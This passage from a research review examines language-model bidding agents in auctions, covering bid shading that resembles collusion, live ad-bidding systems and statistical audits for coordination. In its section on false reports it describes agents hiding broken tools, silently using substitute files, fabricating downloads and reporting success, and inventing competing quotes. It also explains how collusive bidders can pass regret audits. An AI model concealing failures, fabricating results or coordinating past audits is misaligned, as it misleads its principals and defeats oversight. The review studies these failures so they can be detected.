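This closely resembles a bidding ring, although none of the agents needs to know that the others exist. The first advertiser's saving comes entirely from its rival's low bid. Each agent's restraint helps the others, while its own principal gains nothing and risks losing a click that was worth buying. The seller would see several supposedly independent bidders shade their bids by a similar proportion in auction after auction.

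The first-price results suggest that habit is a better explanation than collusion. With three bidders, GPT-4o bids 82% of its value on average, well above the equilibrium of 67%. If every bidder shaded by these averages, the seller would earn 23% more than the benchmark in first-price auctions and 12% less in second-price auctions. A group trying to hold prices down would shade most in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o shades less than the equilibrium there, and its bids look collusive only in second-price auctions. An investigator who can run a suspect agent in test auctions could make the same comparison.

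GPT-4o's habit of bidding below value may also explain part of the low bidding in Fish and colleagues' experiment. A bidder that always offered 82% of value would pay $8.20 for a $10 item, not far above the $7.70 that GPT-4 agents paid with the low-bid hint. But GPT-4o is a later model than GPT-4, and the hint clearly affected the bids.

More capable models do not remove the problem, because they can reason correctly about the wrong auction. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Claude Sonnet 5 normally bid its exact value in second-price auctions. When the researchers restated the same payment rule as a "price to win" set by the highest rival bid, the model's average error rose to $8.70, on items worth at most $49. In 145 plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction instead and concluded that it should bid two-thirds of its value. The same wording raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's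 error from $0.12 to $2.24 but did not affect GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini.

If three copies of a model made Claude Sonnet 5's mistake, they would all bid exactly the same fraction of value and lower the price by a third. Because such a match is hard to attribute to chance, a seller might well conclude that the bidders had colluded on a formula, even though the wording of the seller's own rules could have caused it.

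### False reports to the principal

The most direct test of whether agents lie about their own trades found few false reports. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading firm in which Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played every role. In each of ten rounds, two traders took positions and told a manager, who never saw those positions, what they held. A founder put the firm under varying pressure, up to a threat to take capital from the lower-ranked trader every round.

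The researchers ran two versions of the experiment, each with 1,200 reports. In the first, a fixed rule set the traders' budgets based on what they had actually done, so they could gain nothing by lying. In the second, the manager divided the firm's capital based on the reports. The traders misreported their positions 23 times in the first version (1.9%) and 4 times in the second (0.3%).

If the traders had been lying for gain, they should have made more false reports in the second version. They made fewer, so ordinary mistakes are the likelier explanation. Only three of the four false reports in that version came before a decision about capital, and the traders that made those three received slightly less capital afterwards, on average. However, the test covers only one model, and the traders may not have realized that lying could benefit them.

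Pressure had a clearer effect on whether traders withheld information than on whether they lied. In the first version, traders under pressure withheld useful market signals from each other in 6.1% of decisions, compared with 1.7% without pressure. The second version showed no clear difference. Such withholding harms the firm even if every report to the manager is true.

Agents gave misleading reports far more often when an honest report would have meant admitting failure. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that the models could not complete as instructed. In one type, the agent had to answer a question from a file, but the tool for opening the file was broken. The share of cases in which the agent failed to mention the problem ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-K2. In another type, the folder also contained a readable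 file with a similar name, and GLM-4.5 used that file without saying so in 90% of cases. Some agents that could not download a file made one up and presented it as the real one.

The users in these tasks never asked the agents to lie, but the researchers removed any warnings against fabrication from the prompts. Some prompts also required a fixed format, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Fixed formats made concealment more common, perhaps because they leave no place to say that something went wrong.

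None of these tasks involves bidding, but they suggest when a bidding agent might misreport its spending. A trader in the simulated firm only had to repeat a position it knew, whereas an agent with a broken tool needed to say that it didn't have the answer. A bidding agent may therefore report its spending accurately while it can see the payments, but make up a figure if the billing record fails to load. A daily report with a box marked "amount spent" would resemble the fixed formats in which concealment was most common.

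Agents also lie for their principals. Zhang, Febbo and Saini cite research, including a 2025 *Nature* paper by Köbis and colleagues on delegation and dishonesty, as evidence that AI agents comply with unethical instructions more readily than people do. Andon Labs' agents misled suppliers by inventing competing quotes, and their principal may have profited. Such cases show that models can misreport in business, but not that the principal is at risk.

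### Mistake, unclear instruction or deception

How much deception these experiments found depends on the definition. Guo and colleagues count a report as deceptive if it makes a task look more successful than it was, which a researcher can check against the record without knowing what the model intended. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines scheming more strictly, requiring an agent to distort or withhold information deliberately to pursue a goal that conflicts with the principal's. The broken-file results are deceptive by Guo and colleagues' definition, but they would count as scheming only with evidence of such a goal. The reports alone don't provide that evidence, because a habit of always supplying an answer would produce the same reports.

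Overspending looks like error, because a buyer that pays $950 from a budget of $900 gains nothing for itself, and the weakest models did it most. Shading (bidding below value) in second-price auctions also looks like error, because the models wrote it into their plans and it did not help them.

Unclear instructions better explain other failures. A buyer might reasonably decide that a seller's direct question made it "necessary" to reveal its budget. Zhu, Shah and Parkes also told bidders what attitude to take toward risk, which should not affect bids in a second-price auction with known values. When told to be risk-averse, the four models in the main experiment bid an average of $4.71 below value, compared with $2.67 below without the instruction. When told to seek risk, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 above value. An advertiser may thus get bid suppression if it asks its agent to be careful with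 money, or pay more than its clicks are worth if it asks for boldness.

Numbers in a prompt can have just as strong an effect. Liang and Xu told both sides how much each lost when a deal took longer. Among the factors they varied, these figures accounted for 90% of the explained differences in how the two sides split the gains. A principal could exploit this by misstating its patience to its agent. It could also lose money by entering a number without considering how the agent would use it.

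The evidence for deception is strongest where agents invented files, because an agent is unlikely to fabricate a document, save it under the requested name and report a successful download by misunderstanding. Even in those cases, the experiments do not show what the agent stood to gain. The two versions of the trading firm are a better design for testing bidders. A researcher could base an agent's "bonus" on reported spending in one version and on actual spending in the other, then check whether false reports are more common when the bonus depends on reported spending.

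### Whether violations grow over rounds

None of these experiments shows agents drifting, that is, breaking their limits more often in later rounds. Each negotiation in the budget tests started fresh. The trading firm ran for ten rounds, but four false reports, or even 23, are too few to establish a trend.

The experiments that followed agents over time measured bidding errors or beliefs. Shah and colleagues found no meaningful change in GPT-4o's errors over 15 repeated auctions. The common-value bidders in *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* improved when they saw past outcomes. In TERMS-Bench, the models had to estimate the counterpart's limit, urgency and toughness as they bargained. Over ten rounds, the leading models' estimates stayed equally inaccurate or got worse, even though every offer gave them new information. A bidding agent with the same weakness might increasingly misjudge its market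 while still obeying its budget.

A direct test would give an agent a running budget for several hundred auctions and compare the balance it reports after each one with the true balance. If the agent's notes to itself once record a balance of $400 when only $300 is left, every later bid may rely on the wrong number, and an early arithmetic error could grow into a large overspend. Erasing the notes and supplying the true balance each round would show whether the growth came from copied errors or from a change in how the agent treats its limit. Researchers could build on TERMS-Bench, which already has a mode that links negotiations into longer sessions and carries the agent's cash from one to the next.

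## Evidence from real markets

In two advertising systems with published results from live auctions, a language model sets each campaign's strategy about once an hour and numerical software places the bids. No field study appears to have tested whether such bidders coordinate. The closest evidence comes from advertising agencies that bid for rival clients and from sellers that adopted pricing software.

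### A slow planner and a fast bidder

Ad auctions move too fast for a language model to reason about each bid. A platform may allow a bidder only 100 milliseconds to respond, while the reasoning model in *LBM* takes 2.5 seconds. Language models also handle long lists of numbers badly. A model given only a prompt to choose bid settings spent 74% of the budget and won 289 conversions (sales or sign-ups), while the full LBM system spent 94% and won 382.

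LBM splits the work between two models, which is possible because platforms often adjust bid multipliers only about every half hour. Between adjustments, the larger model processes the results of the last four intervals, compares the cost per conversion with the target, and recommends raising or lowering bids. A smaller model, which responds in 63 milliseconds, combines this recommendation with the campaign's numbers and sets the adjustment.

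The advice affects whether the bidder stays within its principal's cost target. LBM's average cost per conversion was normally 4% below the target. Replacing the advice with a fixed instruction to raise bids pushed the cost to 2.8% above the target, while a fixed instruction to lower bids reduced it to 7.6% below. Both instructions also reduced the number of conversions.

Other systems from 2026 use the language model differently. In SemBid, presented in *On the Role of Language Representations in Auto-Bidding* (Zhu, Luan and colleagues, 2026), the language model converts short sentences about the goal, recent results and strategy into numbers that a separate bidder can use, but makes no decisions. *AIGB-R1* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a large model write one plan before each bidding period. *HOBA* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) and *LangBP* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) update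 the strategy hourly.

All five teams used versions of AuctionNet, Alibaba's simulated ad market. Its score is the value won, reduced if the campaign exceeds its target cost:

score = value · min{(target cost / actual cost)², 1}

A campaign that overshoots its target by 20% keeps 69% of its value. The scores below are for the standard budget. They can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the test conditions differed between rows.

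| System | Score | Best competitor without a language model | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBM | 348 | 334 | No |
| SemBid (market with frequent conversions) | 412 | 392 | No |
| AIGB-R1 | 385 | 376 | No |
| HOBA | 338 | 323 | Yes |
| LangBP | 419 | 398 | Yes |

Each system ranks first in its own paper, but not always in others. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, a numerical bidder called GAVE scored 376, ahead of LBM at 348 and SemBid at 336. Dou and colleagues also rank LBM behind GAVE and three other numerical bidders.

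Language seems to add a little to the numerical data but cannot replace it. In Zhu and colleagues' preliminary tests, numerical data explained 88.0% of the variation in bid settings, text descriptions explained 12.1%, and the two together explained 88.6%. AIGB-R1's score fell from 385 to 367 when the researchers removed the planner and trained the numerical bidder alone.

The benchmark results give limited evidence about faithfulness. LBM reports actual costs relative to the target, but SemBid reports only the combined score, which can be high even when the bidder misses its target. SemBid's test environment also discards bids that a campaign can't afford, so the results can't show whether the bidder would have stayed within budget without that check.

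### Two live tests

HOBA, developed at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, is the clearest case of a language model influencing bids for many real advertisers. Every hour, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads a summary of a campaign's results and up to three similar past cases, then sets limits, including the lowest and highest bids and the pace of spending. Every two minutes, a learning algorithm chooses one of several numerical bidders to work within those limits.

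Ordinary software checks the language model's output and keeps the bid limits between 0.1 and 3 times the target cost. If the output is still invalid after three retries, the software returns to the last valid settings. It also limits how much each bid can change, usually to 20% of the previous bid. A mistake by GPT-4o can therefore make a campaign bid badly for an hour, but it can't produce an arbitrarily high bid.

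In the main test, from 8 to 14 December 2025, the new system ran 4,982 campaigns.

| Measure | Previous system | HOBA |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns within target cost, weighted by spending | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Share of budget spent | 94.2% | 97.8% |
| Value of conversions | $18.5 million | $20.0 million |
| Value per dollar spent | 2.15 | 2.22 |

The language model may not account for most of the improvement, because the old system lacked both HOBA's planner and its method for choosing between numerical bidders. In benchmark tests, the score fell by 10.7% without that selection method, by 6.8% when fixed rules replaced GPT-4o, and by 4.8% when a small trained network replaced it.

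LangBP ran in a seven-day live test on a large shopping platform. Most of its developers work at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. LangBP's language model recommends whether to raise, hold or lower bids, and how large a refund to give. The platform can give a refund by charging a campaign less than the auction price for later wins if the campaign has been paying too much relative to its target. A numerical model turns the recommendations into settings every ten minutes.

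Compared with an existing system that also gave refunds, LangBP increased the value delivered to advertisers by 3.34% and spending by 1.86%. The share of campaigns that met their return target rose by 1.83 percentage points. This measure is generous because it counts any return within 20% of the target, so a shop that asked for $2 of sales per advertising dollar and got $1.60 would count as a success.

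The refunds could also mislead an outsider looking for collusion. Someone who saw only the final charges might mistake a refund for a low winning bid.

Advertisers spent more under both new systems, so neither test shows an obvious loss to the seller. But these tests were poorly suited to finding coordination. HOBA's main test covered 20% of ads. If the platform chose them at random, two rival campaigns would both have had the new bidder only 4% of the time. If those pairs competed less, the average would barely have changed, and lower prices would also have benefited rivals in the comparison group.

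HOBA's advantage in value per dollar grew slightly as more campaigns used it, from 3.0% with 5% of ads to 3.3% with 20% and 3.5% with all of them. If the system had helped advertisers only by outbidding less capable rivals, the gain should have shrunk as those rivals adopted it too. Softer competition could explain the increase, but so could less wasteful bidding or the approach of Christmas. The last phase also had no campaigns left on the old system for comparison.

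### Outside agents in advertising accounts

Advertisers can also connect their own language models to a platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Rijo (2026) describes MCP in *Explaining MCP* as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. An assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT can use it to read a campaign report and, on some platforms, to change the campaign.

Access spread quickly in 2026. Rijo's *Innovid gains Meta campaign data in NIVO through ads MCP integration* (2026) reports that Meta opened its connection to every developer on 16 July. Bhavin M.'s *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X all had official connections by late November.

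Ad platforms differ widely in what they let agents do. X offers 23 tools, ten of which can change live accounts, but a person must activate any campaign that an agent creates (Rijo, 2026, *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*). Google's November version lets agents change labels and ad materials but not budgets. The standard installation allowed these changes even though Google's guide still called the connection read-only (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets*). An advertiser who relied on the guide could have given an agent more power than intended.

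An agent that edits a campaign usually leaves the bidding to the platform's own software, which adds another step where a number can be false. The shoe shop might tell its assistant to spend $1,000 a day, and the assistant might enter $1,500 or report the wrong setting back to the shop. The assistant could also enter a false budget deliberately, expecting the platform's bidder to win more that way. The platform would record the number entered, but only the shop and its assistant would know what the shop had asked for.

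### One agency bidding for rivals

Advertising agencies have long bid for competing clients, and they show how a shared agent can reduce a seller's revenue without any agreement between its principals. Suppose an agency's clients hold the top two slots on a search page. The first bids $5 per click and the second bids $3, while an outsider in the third slot bids $1, the full amount a click is worth to it. Each advertiser pays the bid below its own, so the first client pays $3 and the second pays $1.

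The agency can cut the second client's bid to $1.01. Both clients keep their slots, and the first now pays only $1.01 per click. The outsider won't bid higher, because the second slot would cost it more than a click is worth. The search engine earns $1.99 less on every click in the top slot, and neither client gives anything up. In a single-item auction, by contrast, a client that stays out to help another gets nothing.

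*Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) finds that when advertisers share a bidding agency, revenue and efficiency can both fall in the generalized second-price auction. An auction in which each winner pays for the loss it imposes on the other bidders does better on both measures, although it is known to be vulnerable to collusion.

*From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2021) uses data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions to test whether Google earned less in markets where a few agencies controlled more of the demand. Decarolis and Rovigatti identified which agencies represented which advertisers and grouped related keywords into markets.

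Simply comparing markets could mislead, because whatever leads advertisers to choose the same agency may also affect prices. Decarolis and Rovigatti therefore used mergers and acquisitions among agencies, which can leave two competing advertisers with the same bidder although neither chose to share one. They estimate that the average rise in concentration from such deals reduced Google's revenue by about 11%.

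This is good evidence that concentration among bidding agents costs the seller money, but coordination may not explain the whole loss. A larger agency also has more data and may have better software, so it might avoid overpaying even for a client with no rivals at the agency.

In a later study, *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2023), Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues used private data from a major search engine to test whether agencies' bids fitted coordinated or competitive bidding. They detected coordination in 55% of the cases in which one agency bid for several advertisers in the same auction. They estimate that this coordination cost the search engine at most 5.3% to 10.4% of its revenue.

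One language model bidding for all of an agency's clients could have the same effect. HOBA, a platform's own bidder, also uses one language model for rival campaigns, but a platform that sells the ads has little reason to build a bidder that suppresses bids and lowers its revenue. Outside agents that serve several rivals are probably a greater risk to the seller.

### Indirect evidence from pricing software

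Field studies of pricing provide rare evidence of what happens when separate firms adopt algorithms. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred this from sudden shifts in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

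Margins rose by about 9% at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors, but not at adopting stations without any. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. If the software had only been better at finding profitable prices, stations without competitors should have gained too. This suggests that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show how, because the researchers could not see the algorithms.

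*The Rise of AI Pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers many more industries but offers weaker evidence about competition. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertises a pricing job that requires AI skills. Adopters' markups (the gap between price and cost), sales and employment all grew faster than those of other firms, and adopters were larger and more productive to begin with. Their higher markups could therefore reflect better products or lower costs. The software a firm used also cannot be determined from a job advertisement.

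Both studies concern sellers, and neither concerns language models. The petrol study is still a useful guide for research on bidding because it compares markets where one rival adopted with markets where all did. HOBA's live test did not make that comparison.

### Agents trading real goods

*Project Deal* (2026), an Anthropic experiment, tested language models with real principals and real goods. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then posted offers and haggled without checking back with their principals. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

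Most participants were satisfied, but their satisfaction did not reflect how well their agents had bargained. In some versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave people either a stronger or a weaker Claude model. The stronger model's prices were better by a few dollars per item on average, both when selling and when buying. People with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model rated theirs.

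A principal may therefore be unable to tell that its agent is doing a poor job, even when it receives every item and sees every price. An advertiser making thousands of small purchases would find it even harder to tell. However, Project Deal was a friendly market among colleagues with little at stake. Its agents bargained over different items instead of meeting the same rivals in repeated auctions, so it offers little evidence about collusion or drift.

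### What outsiders cannot see

Field data usually don't show what an item was worth to the principal or what the principal told its agent, the two facts an investigator most needs. Without them, an investigator can't tell a bidder that is holding back from one that is only following a return target. Bids in auctions for the right to build Ethereum blocks are public, but the bidders' instructions are still private.

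Misreporting is just as hard to observe. A platform can see the budget entered for a campaign but not the limit the advertiser had in mind, and the advertiser can usually see only its own account. An investigator would need the original instruction, the agent's log and the platform's billing record to find out whether an outside agent had misstated a budget or its spending.

Outsiders also rarely know which bidders use a language model. The petrol researchers could infer adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, but this would be harder with a system like HOBA, where a language model changes settings hourly and a numerical bidder places every bid. If prices fell after an upgrade, the cause could be the language model, the new numerical software, or a change in the auction's rules.

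Platforms could run a better test because they control when campaigns get a new bidder. They could randomly assign keyword markets to have either one advertiser or all advertisers use the bidder. If prices fell only in markets where all advertisers used it, after accounting for differences in value and budget, coordination would be a serious possibility. A third group of markets could get the same numerical software without the language model, to separate the software's effect from the model's.

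Some platforms already divide their traffic for live tests. The test of *PRO-Bid* (2026), a bidder that generates its settings from past campaign data, gave 10% of a shopping platform's traffic to the new system and 10% to the old one. Splitting by auction could also reveal an effect on prices if every advertiser in one group of auctions used the new bidder. But each campaign would need a separate budget for each group, because money saved in one could otherwise raise bids in the other.

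## Statistical tests for coordination between bidders

An auditor who can't run an experiment on a live market has to look for coordination in records. These may be one bidder's bids, all the bids in a market, or the agents' prompts and logs. Each kind of record allows different tests, and every test can flag some innocent behaviour as collusion.

### Comparing bids with a benchmark

A price-level test compares one firm's prices or bids with the level that competition should produce. Economists often express the gap as a collusion index, which Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, define as

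index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means competition and 1 means joint monopoly. The GPT-5.2 sellers in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment have an index of 0.43. Two bidders reach the equivalent of joint monopoly when they both bid zero and split the item. The GPT-4 bidders with the low-bid hint earned about $1.15 each on a $10 item, out of a possible $5, which gives an index of 0.23.

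Both scores depend on the benchmark. The second assumes that each bidder knows the item is worth $10 to its rival too. If bidders knew only their own values, the benchmark would be $5, and an average bid of $7.70 would look unusually aggressive. An auditor therefore needs to know the item's value, the number of rivals, what the bidders knew about each other, and their goals. Goals matter because bidders that want a high return on investment bid low in first-price auctions even without coordinating.

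Auditors rarely know a bidder's value, but they can sometimes narrow it down. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a method that needs only bid records and the auction's rules. The auditor picks a possible value and calculates what the bidder would have earned from each alternative bid. If another bid would have earned far more, that value is unlikely to explain the bidder's behaviour.

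This method assumes that the bidder wants profit and is reasonably good at getting it, so it can give the wrong answer when bidders collude. Suppose two agents always tie at $7.70 for an item worth $10, although either could nearly double its profit by bidding $7.71. If the item were worth only $7.72, an agent would average one cent per round whether it bid $7.70 or $7.71, so neither would gain by outbidding the other. An auditor might therefore conclude that the item is worth $7.72 and that the agents are competing hard.

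### Regret audits

A regret audit measures how much more a firm could have earned, given what its rivals did. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose such an audit for sellers. They reason that a seller is not colluding if its prices are close to the best response to market conditions, including its rivals' prices. Their measure is calibrated regret:

R = max over σ of (1/T) · Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

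Here pₜ is the price in round t, uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round, and T is the number of rounds. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example $0.60 whenever the seller charged $0.66.

In the paper's example, two sellers have costs of $0.10 and $0.20 per unit, and buyers' values for each product range evenly from $0 to $1. Seller 2 always charges $0.66. Seller 1 can recognize buyers who value both products at $0.50 or less. It charges them $0.30 and charges everyone else $0.66. These assumptions imply the following profits for seller 1:

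| Seller 1's prices | Profit per 1,000 buyers |
|---|---|
| $0.30 to low-value buyers, $0.66 to the rest (what it did) | $178 |
| $0.52 to everyone (the best single price) | $177 |
| $0.30 to low-value buyers, $0.60 to the rest | $191 |
| $0.30 to low-value buyers, $0.52 to the rest (the best replacement) | $197 |

A simpler measure of regret, which compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price, detects no problem here. Calibrated regret, however, is $19 per 1,000 buyers, because whenever seller 1 charged $0.66, it could have earned more by undercutting its rival.

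The distinction also matters for bidders. Kolumbus and Nisan's two agents that cycle through the same four bids have no regret by the simpler measure. Their calibrated regret is about 0.27 per round, as much as their entire profit, because either agent could have won every auction instead of half by bidding slightly more in each round.

Passing the audit means that the seller's recorded prices were close to a best response for at least one plausible cost. It doesn't certify the algorithm. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and passes if it runs the competitive one. Sellers whose prices move together can also pass. For example, hotels in a business district may all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher.

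Overstated costs can defeat the audit. In the 2025 paper's simulation, a Q-learning seller with a true cost of 0.1 had a regret of about 0.012. If the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.3, the regret was only about 0.003, which was low enough to pass. The equivalent problem for a bidder is an understated value, as in the $7.72 example.

The audit needs a lot of data because sales records don't show what other prices would have earned. An auditor has to estimate this from the occasions when the algorithm chose those prices, and needs to know how likely each choice was. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices and uses each at least 5% of the time. The formula in Hartline and colleagues' 2025 paper guarantees that an auditor can distinguish a regret of 5% of the highest price from one of 10%, with 95% confidence, only after about 290 million rounds.

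Auctions can be much easier to audit, because an auditor who has every bid and knows the rules can calculate exactly what a bidder would have won and paid with any other bid. If the auditor also knows what the items are worth to the bidder, a few hundred rounds are enough to measure the bidder's regret over those rounds.

### Why a faithful value maximizer could fail

Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a seller can fail their audit without colluding if its algorithm doesn't maximize profit. They consider this a minor problem because sellers use pricing algorithms to make a profit. Many advertising bidders, however, maximize value instead of profit. No published study appears to have run the audit on such bidders, but the audit's formula implies that they can fail even when they faithfully pursue their principals' goals.

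Suppose a click is worth $10 to an advertiser with a return target of 2, and its agent bids $5 in every first-price auction. The highest rival bid is always $5.50. A profit maximizer would have bid $5.51 and earned $4.49 per click, so the audit would find a regret of $4.49 per click, and the agent would seem to be holding down its bids. But a $10 click bought for $5.51 returns 1.81 times its price, which is below the advertiser's target.

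A value maximizer with a return target of 1 could fail for the opposite reason. If it bids the full $10 against the same rival, it wins every click and earns no profit. Its regret is also $4.49, although its high bids benefit the seller.

In second-price auctions, a value maximizer may pass a test for profit maximization by accident. An agent that always bids 1.5 times its value bids exactly like a profit maximizer whose values are 50% higher, so an auditor who doesn't know the true values would see nothing wrong.

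An audit for value maximizers would instead have to measure how much more value the agent could have won by consistently replacing its bids without exceeding its budget or missing its return target. Both agents in the first-price examples would have zero regret by this measure. But the auditor would need to know the agents' true limits. The two advertisers in Feng and colleagues' model who understated their budgets to lower the price would pass if the auditor relied on the budgets they declared.

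### What one bidder's history cannot show

Bidders can reduce a seller's revenue without lowering their average bids. Suppose two bidders each make bids that are uniformly distributed between $0 and $10. The higher bid averages $6.67 if the bids are independent, but $5 if they are always identical. Identical bids therefore reduce the seller's revenue in a first-price auction by a quarter, even though each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases.

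We get the $6.67 by measuring bids as fractions of $10 and averaging the chance that at least one bid is above x, over all x from 0 to 1. The chance that two independent bids are both below x is x², so the chance that at least one is above x is 1 − x², which averages 2/3, or $6.67. For identical bids, the chance is 1 − x, which averages 1/2, or $5.

Xu and colleagues prove that a test based on one bidder's history can't detect this kind of coordination. A test that wrongly flags 5% of independent bidders will also flag 5% of coordinated ones, no matter how much data is used. Pairwise tests, which check whether two bidders' bids move together, can detect it. In simulations with eight bidders, two of them coordinated, pairwise tests detected the coordination almost every time given enough data, while single-bidder tests did no better than chance.

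The proof requires that whatever links the two bidders changes independently from round to round. If the link persists, a bidder's successive bids start to resemble each other, and a test of that bidder's bids alone can detect the resemblance. This could matter for language model agents, whose notes carry over between rounds.

Xu and colleagues find that regret audits also miss this coordination, for a different reason. Honest bids contain some unexplained variation, and each random departure from the best bid adds to the bidder's regret. In their simulations, coordinated bidders had no more regret than independent bidders with equally variable bids. An auditor who sets the regret threshold high enough to pass the independent bidders would therefore pass the coordinated ones too. Xu and colleagues test this in a range of settings but don't prove it in general.

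### Correlation between copies of a model

Two firms could end up with linked bids just by using the same language model. Xu and colleagues tested this with twenty models from nineteen developers. They gave each model three different prompts, making sixty agents, and had them bid in first-price auctions for 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The agents saw six facts about each order they bid on, such as its size and urgency.

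Agents that see the same facts will naturally bid somewhat alike, so the researchers removed the part of each bid that these facts could explain and measured the correlation in what was left. At a temperature of 0.3, the average correlation was 0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) between two agents using the same model and 0.0001 between agents using different models. The same-model figure ranged from about −0.05 to 0.17 depending on the developer, so not every model showed the effect.

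A correlation of 0.053 would cost a seller very little. If two bids each follow a bell curve with an average of $10 and a standard deviation of $1, the correlation lowers the average winning bid by about 1.5 cents. It is also hard to detect, since an auditor would need about 1,400 shared auctions to have a 50% chance of finding it in one pair of otherwise independent bidders.

The correlation weakened as temperature rose and was close to zero at 0.6 and above. The tests mostly used small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. More capable models might bid more alike if they all work out the same best bid, or less alike if they make better use of their separate instructions.

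The measured correlation also depends on what the auditor knows. When the test controlled for only two of the six facts, the same-model correlation doubled to 0.110, and the correlation between different models was 0.023. An auditor who lacks some of the information that bidders share will overstate how closely the bidders are linked.

### When honest bidders are already correlated

A pairwise screen is useful only if ordinary rivals' bids are close to independent, and in one live market they are not. Xu and colleagues studied auctions on Ethereum, a public blockchain, where firms called builders bid for the right to supply the next batch of transactions. The data cover 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days.

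To flag at most 5% of ordinary pairs of bidders, an auditor would have to tolerate correlations of up to 0.81, even after excluding pairs known to belong to the same operator. Also excluding pairs that submitted their bids at the same times lowered this limit to 0.50. The lower limit assumes that those pairs share infrastructure, and it is too low if some are real competitors.

More data would not solve the problem, because the ordinary pairs really are correlated. For 55 pairs with at least 3,000 auctions in common, using 3,000 auctions instead of 100 reduced the correlation that chance alone could produce from 0.15 to 0.03, but reduced the level an auditor would have to tolerate only from 0.91 to 0.89.

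A screen with such a high threshold could miss costly coordination. The researchers estimate that five builders whose bids had a correlation of 0.50 could take 4.6% of the sellers' revenue without standing out. The screen would also flag lawful behaviour. Five pairs of bidding identities had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other, but each pair belonged to a single operator.

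The Ethereum bidders are not language models, so their data don't show how language models behave in a market. Advertisers' bids may well be correlated too, because advertisers respond to the same users and seasons. An advertising platform knows more about these shared causes than an outsider does, so it could remove more of their effect.

### Counting independent decision-makers

Lawful common control and secret coordination can look the same in bid data, so Xu and colleagues propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market. They use the Herfindahl index, which sums the squares of the bidders' shares. Ten equal bidders give an index of 0.1, and two give 0.5. For one day of Ethereum data, they measured each bidder's share by how often it had the highest bid.

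| How the auditor counts bidders | Number of bidders | Index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bidding identity separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15 |
| Identities grouped by known operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4 |
| Also grouped by similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 4 |

One market was about as competitive as a market with four equal bidders, though it appeared to have the competition of fifteen. Most of this reduction came from using ownership records to group bidders. Grouping by similar bidding alone was unreliable. At one setting, it merged two separate operators and split another operator's identities into different groups. The ownership records covered only half of the builders because they identified only those that had won an auction.

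Counting decision-makers suits advertising better than correlation screens do, because platforms often know which agency manages an account. An agency whose single agent sets bids for four rivals would count as one decision-maker. Two firms that separately use the same language model should usually count as two if their bids are as weakly related as in the experiment. A seller could use the count to judge how much competition to expect, but not to show that anyone had coordinated.

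### Screens from public procurement

Economists have long looked for bid rigging in public procurement, where governments buy through reverse auctions. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, examined about 7,100 municipal and 78,000 national auctions for public works in Japan. For each bid they calculated

Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / reserve price

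The reserve price is the most the government will pay. A negative Δ means the firm won, and a small positive Δ means it narrowly lost. Surprisingly few bids had a Δ close to zero, which left a gap between winning and losing bids. Such a gap would be expected if a cartel had chosen the winner and its other members had bid safely above that firm.

An isolated winning bid is suspicious because the winner could have asked for more. If a firm raises its bid by 1% and its chance of winning falls by less than 1%, its expected revenue rises and its expected costs don't. A competitive firm should therefore have raised its bid already, whatever its costs.

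Chassang and colleagues examined how small changes to a firm's bid would have affected its chance of winning in the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion before October 2009. Raising a bid by 0.08% would hardly have changed the chance, while cutting it by 2% would have raised the chance from 22.6% to 66.2%. Low costs could explain why a firm didn't risk a higher bid, but a firm with low costs would have gained by cutting its bid. If firms earn a markup of at least 2.5%, at most about 40% of the bids could have been competitive.

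Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data, and in three of them the gap around zero disappeared afterwards. Firms in the fourth group, which initially denied the charges, seem to have kept colluding for some time. But failing the test doesn't prove collusion, because a firm that consistently misjudges its rivals' bids could fail it too.

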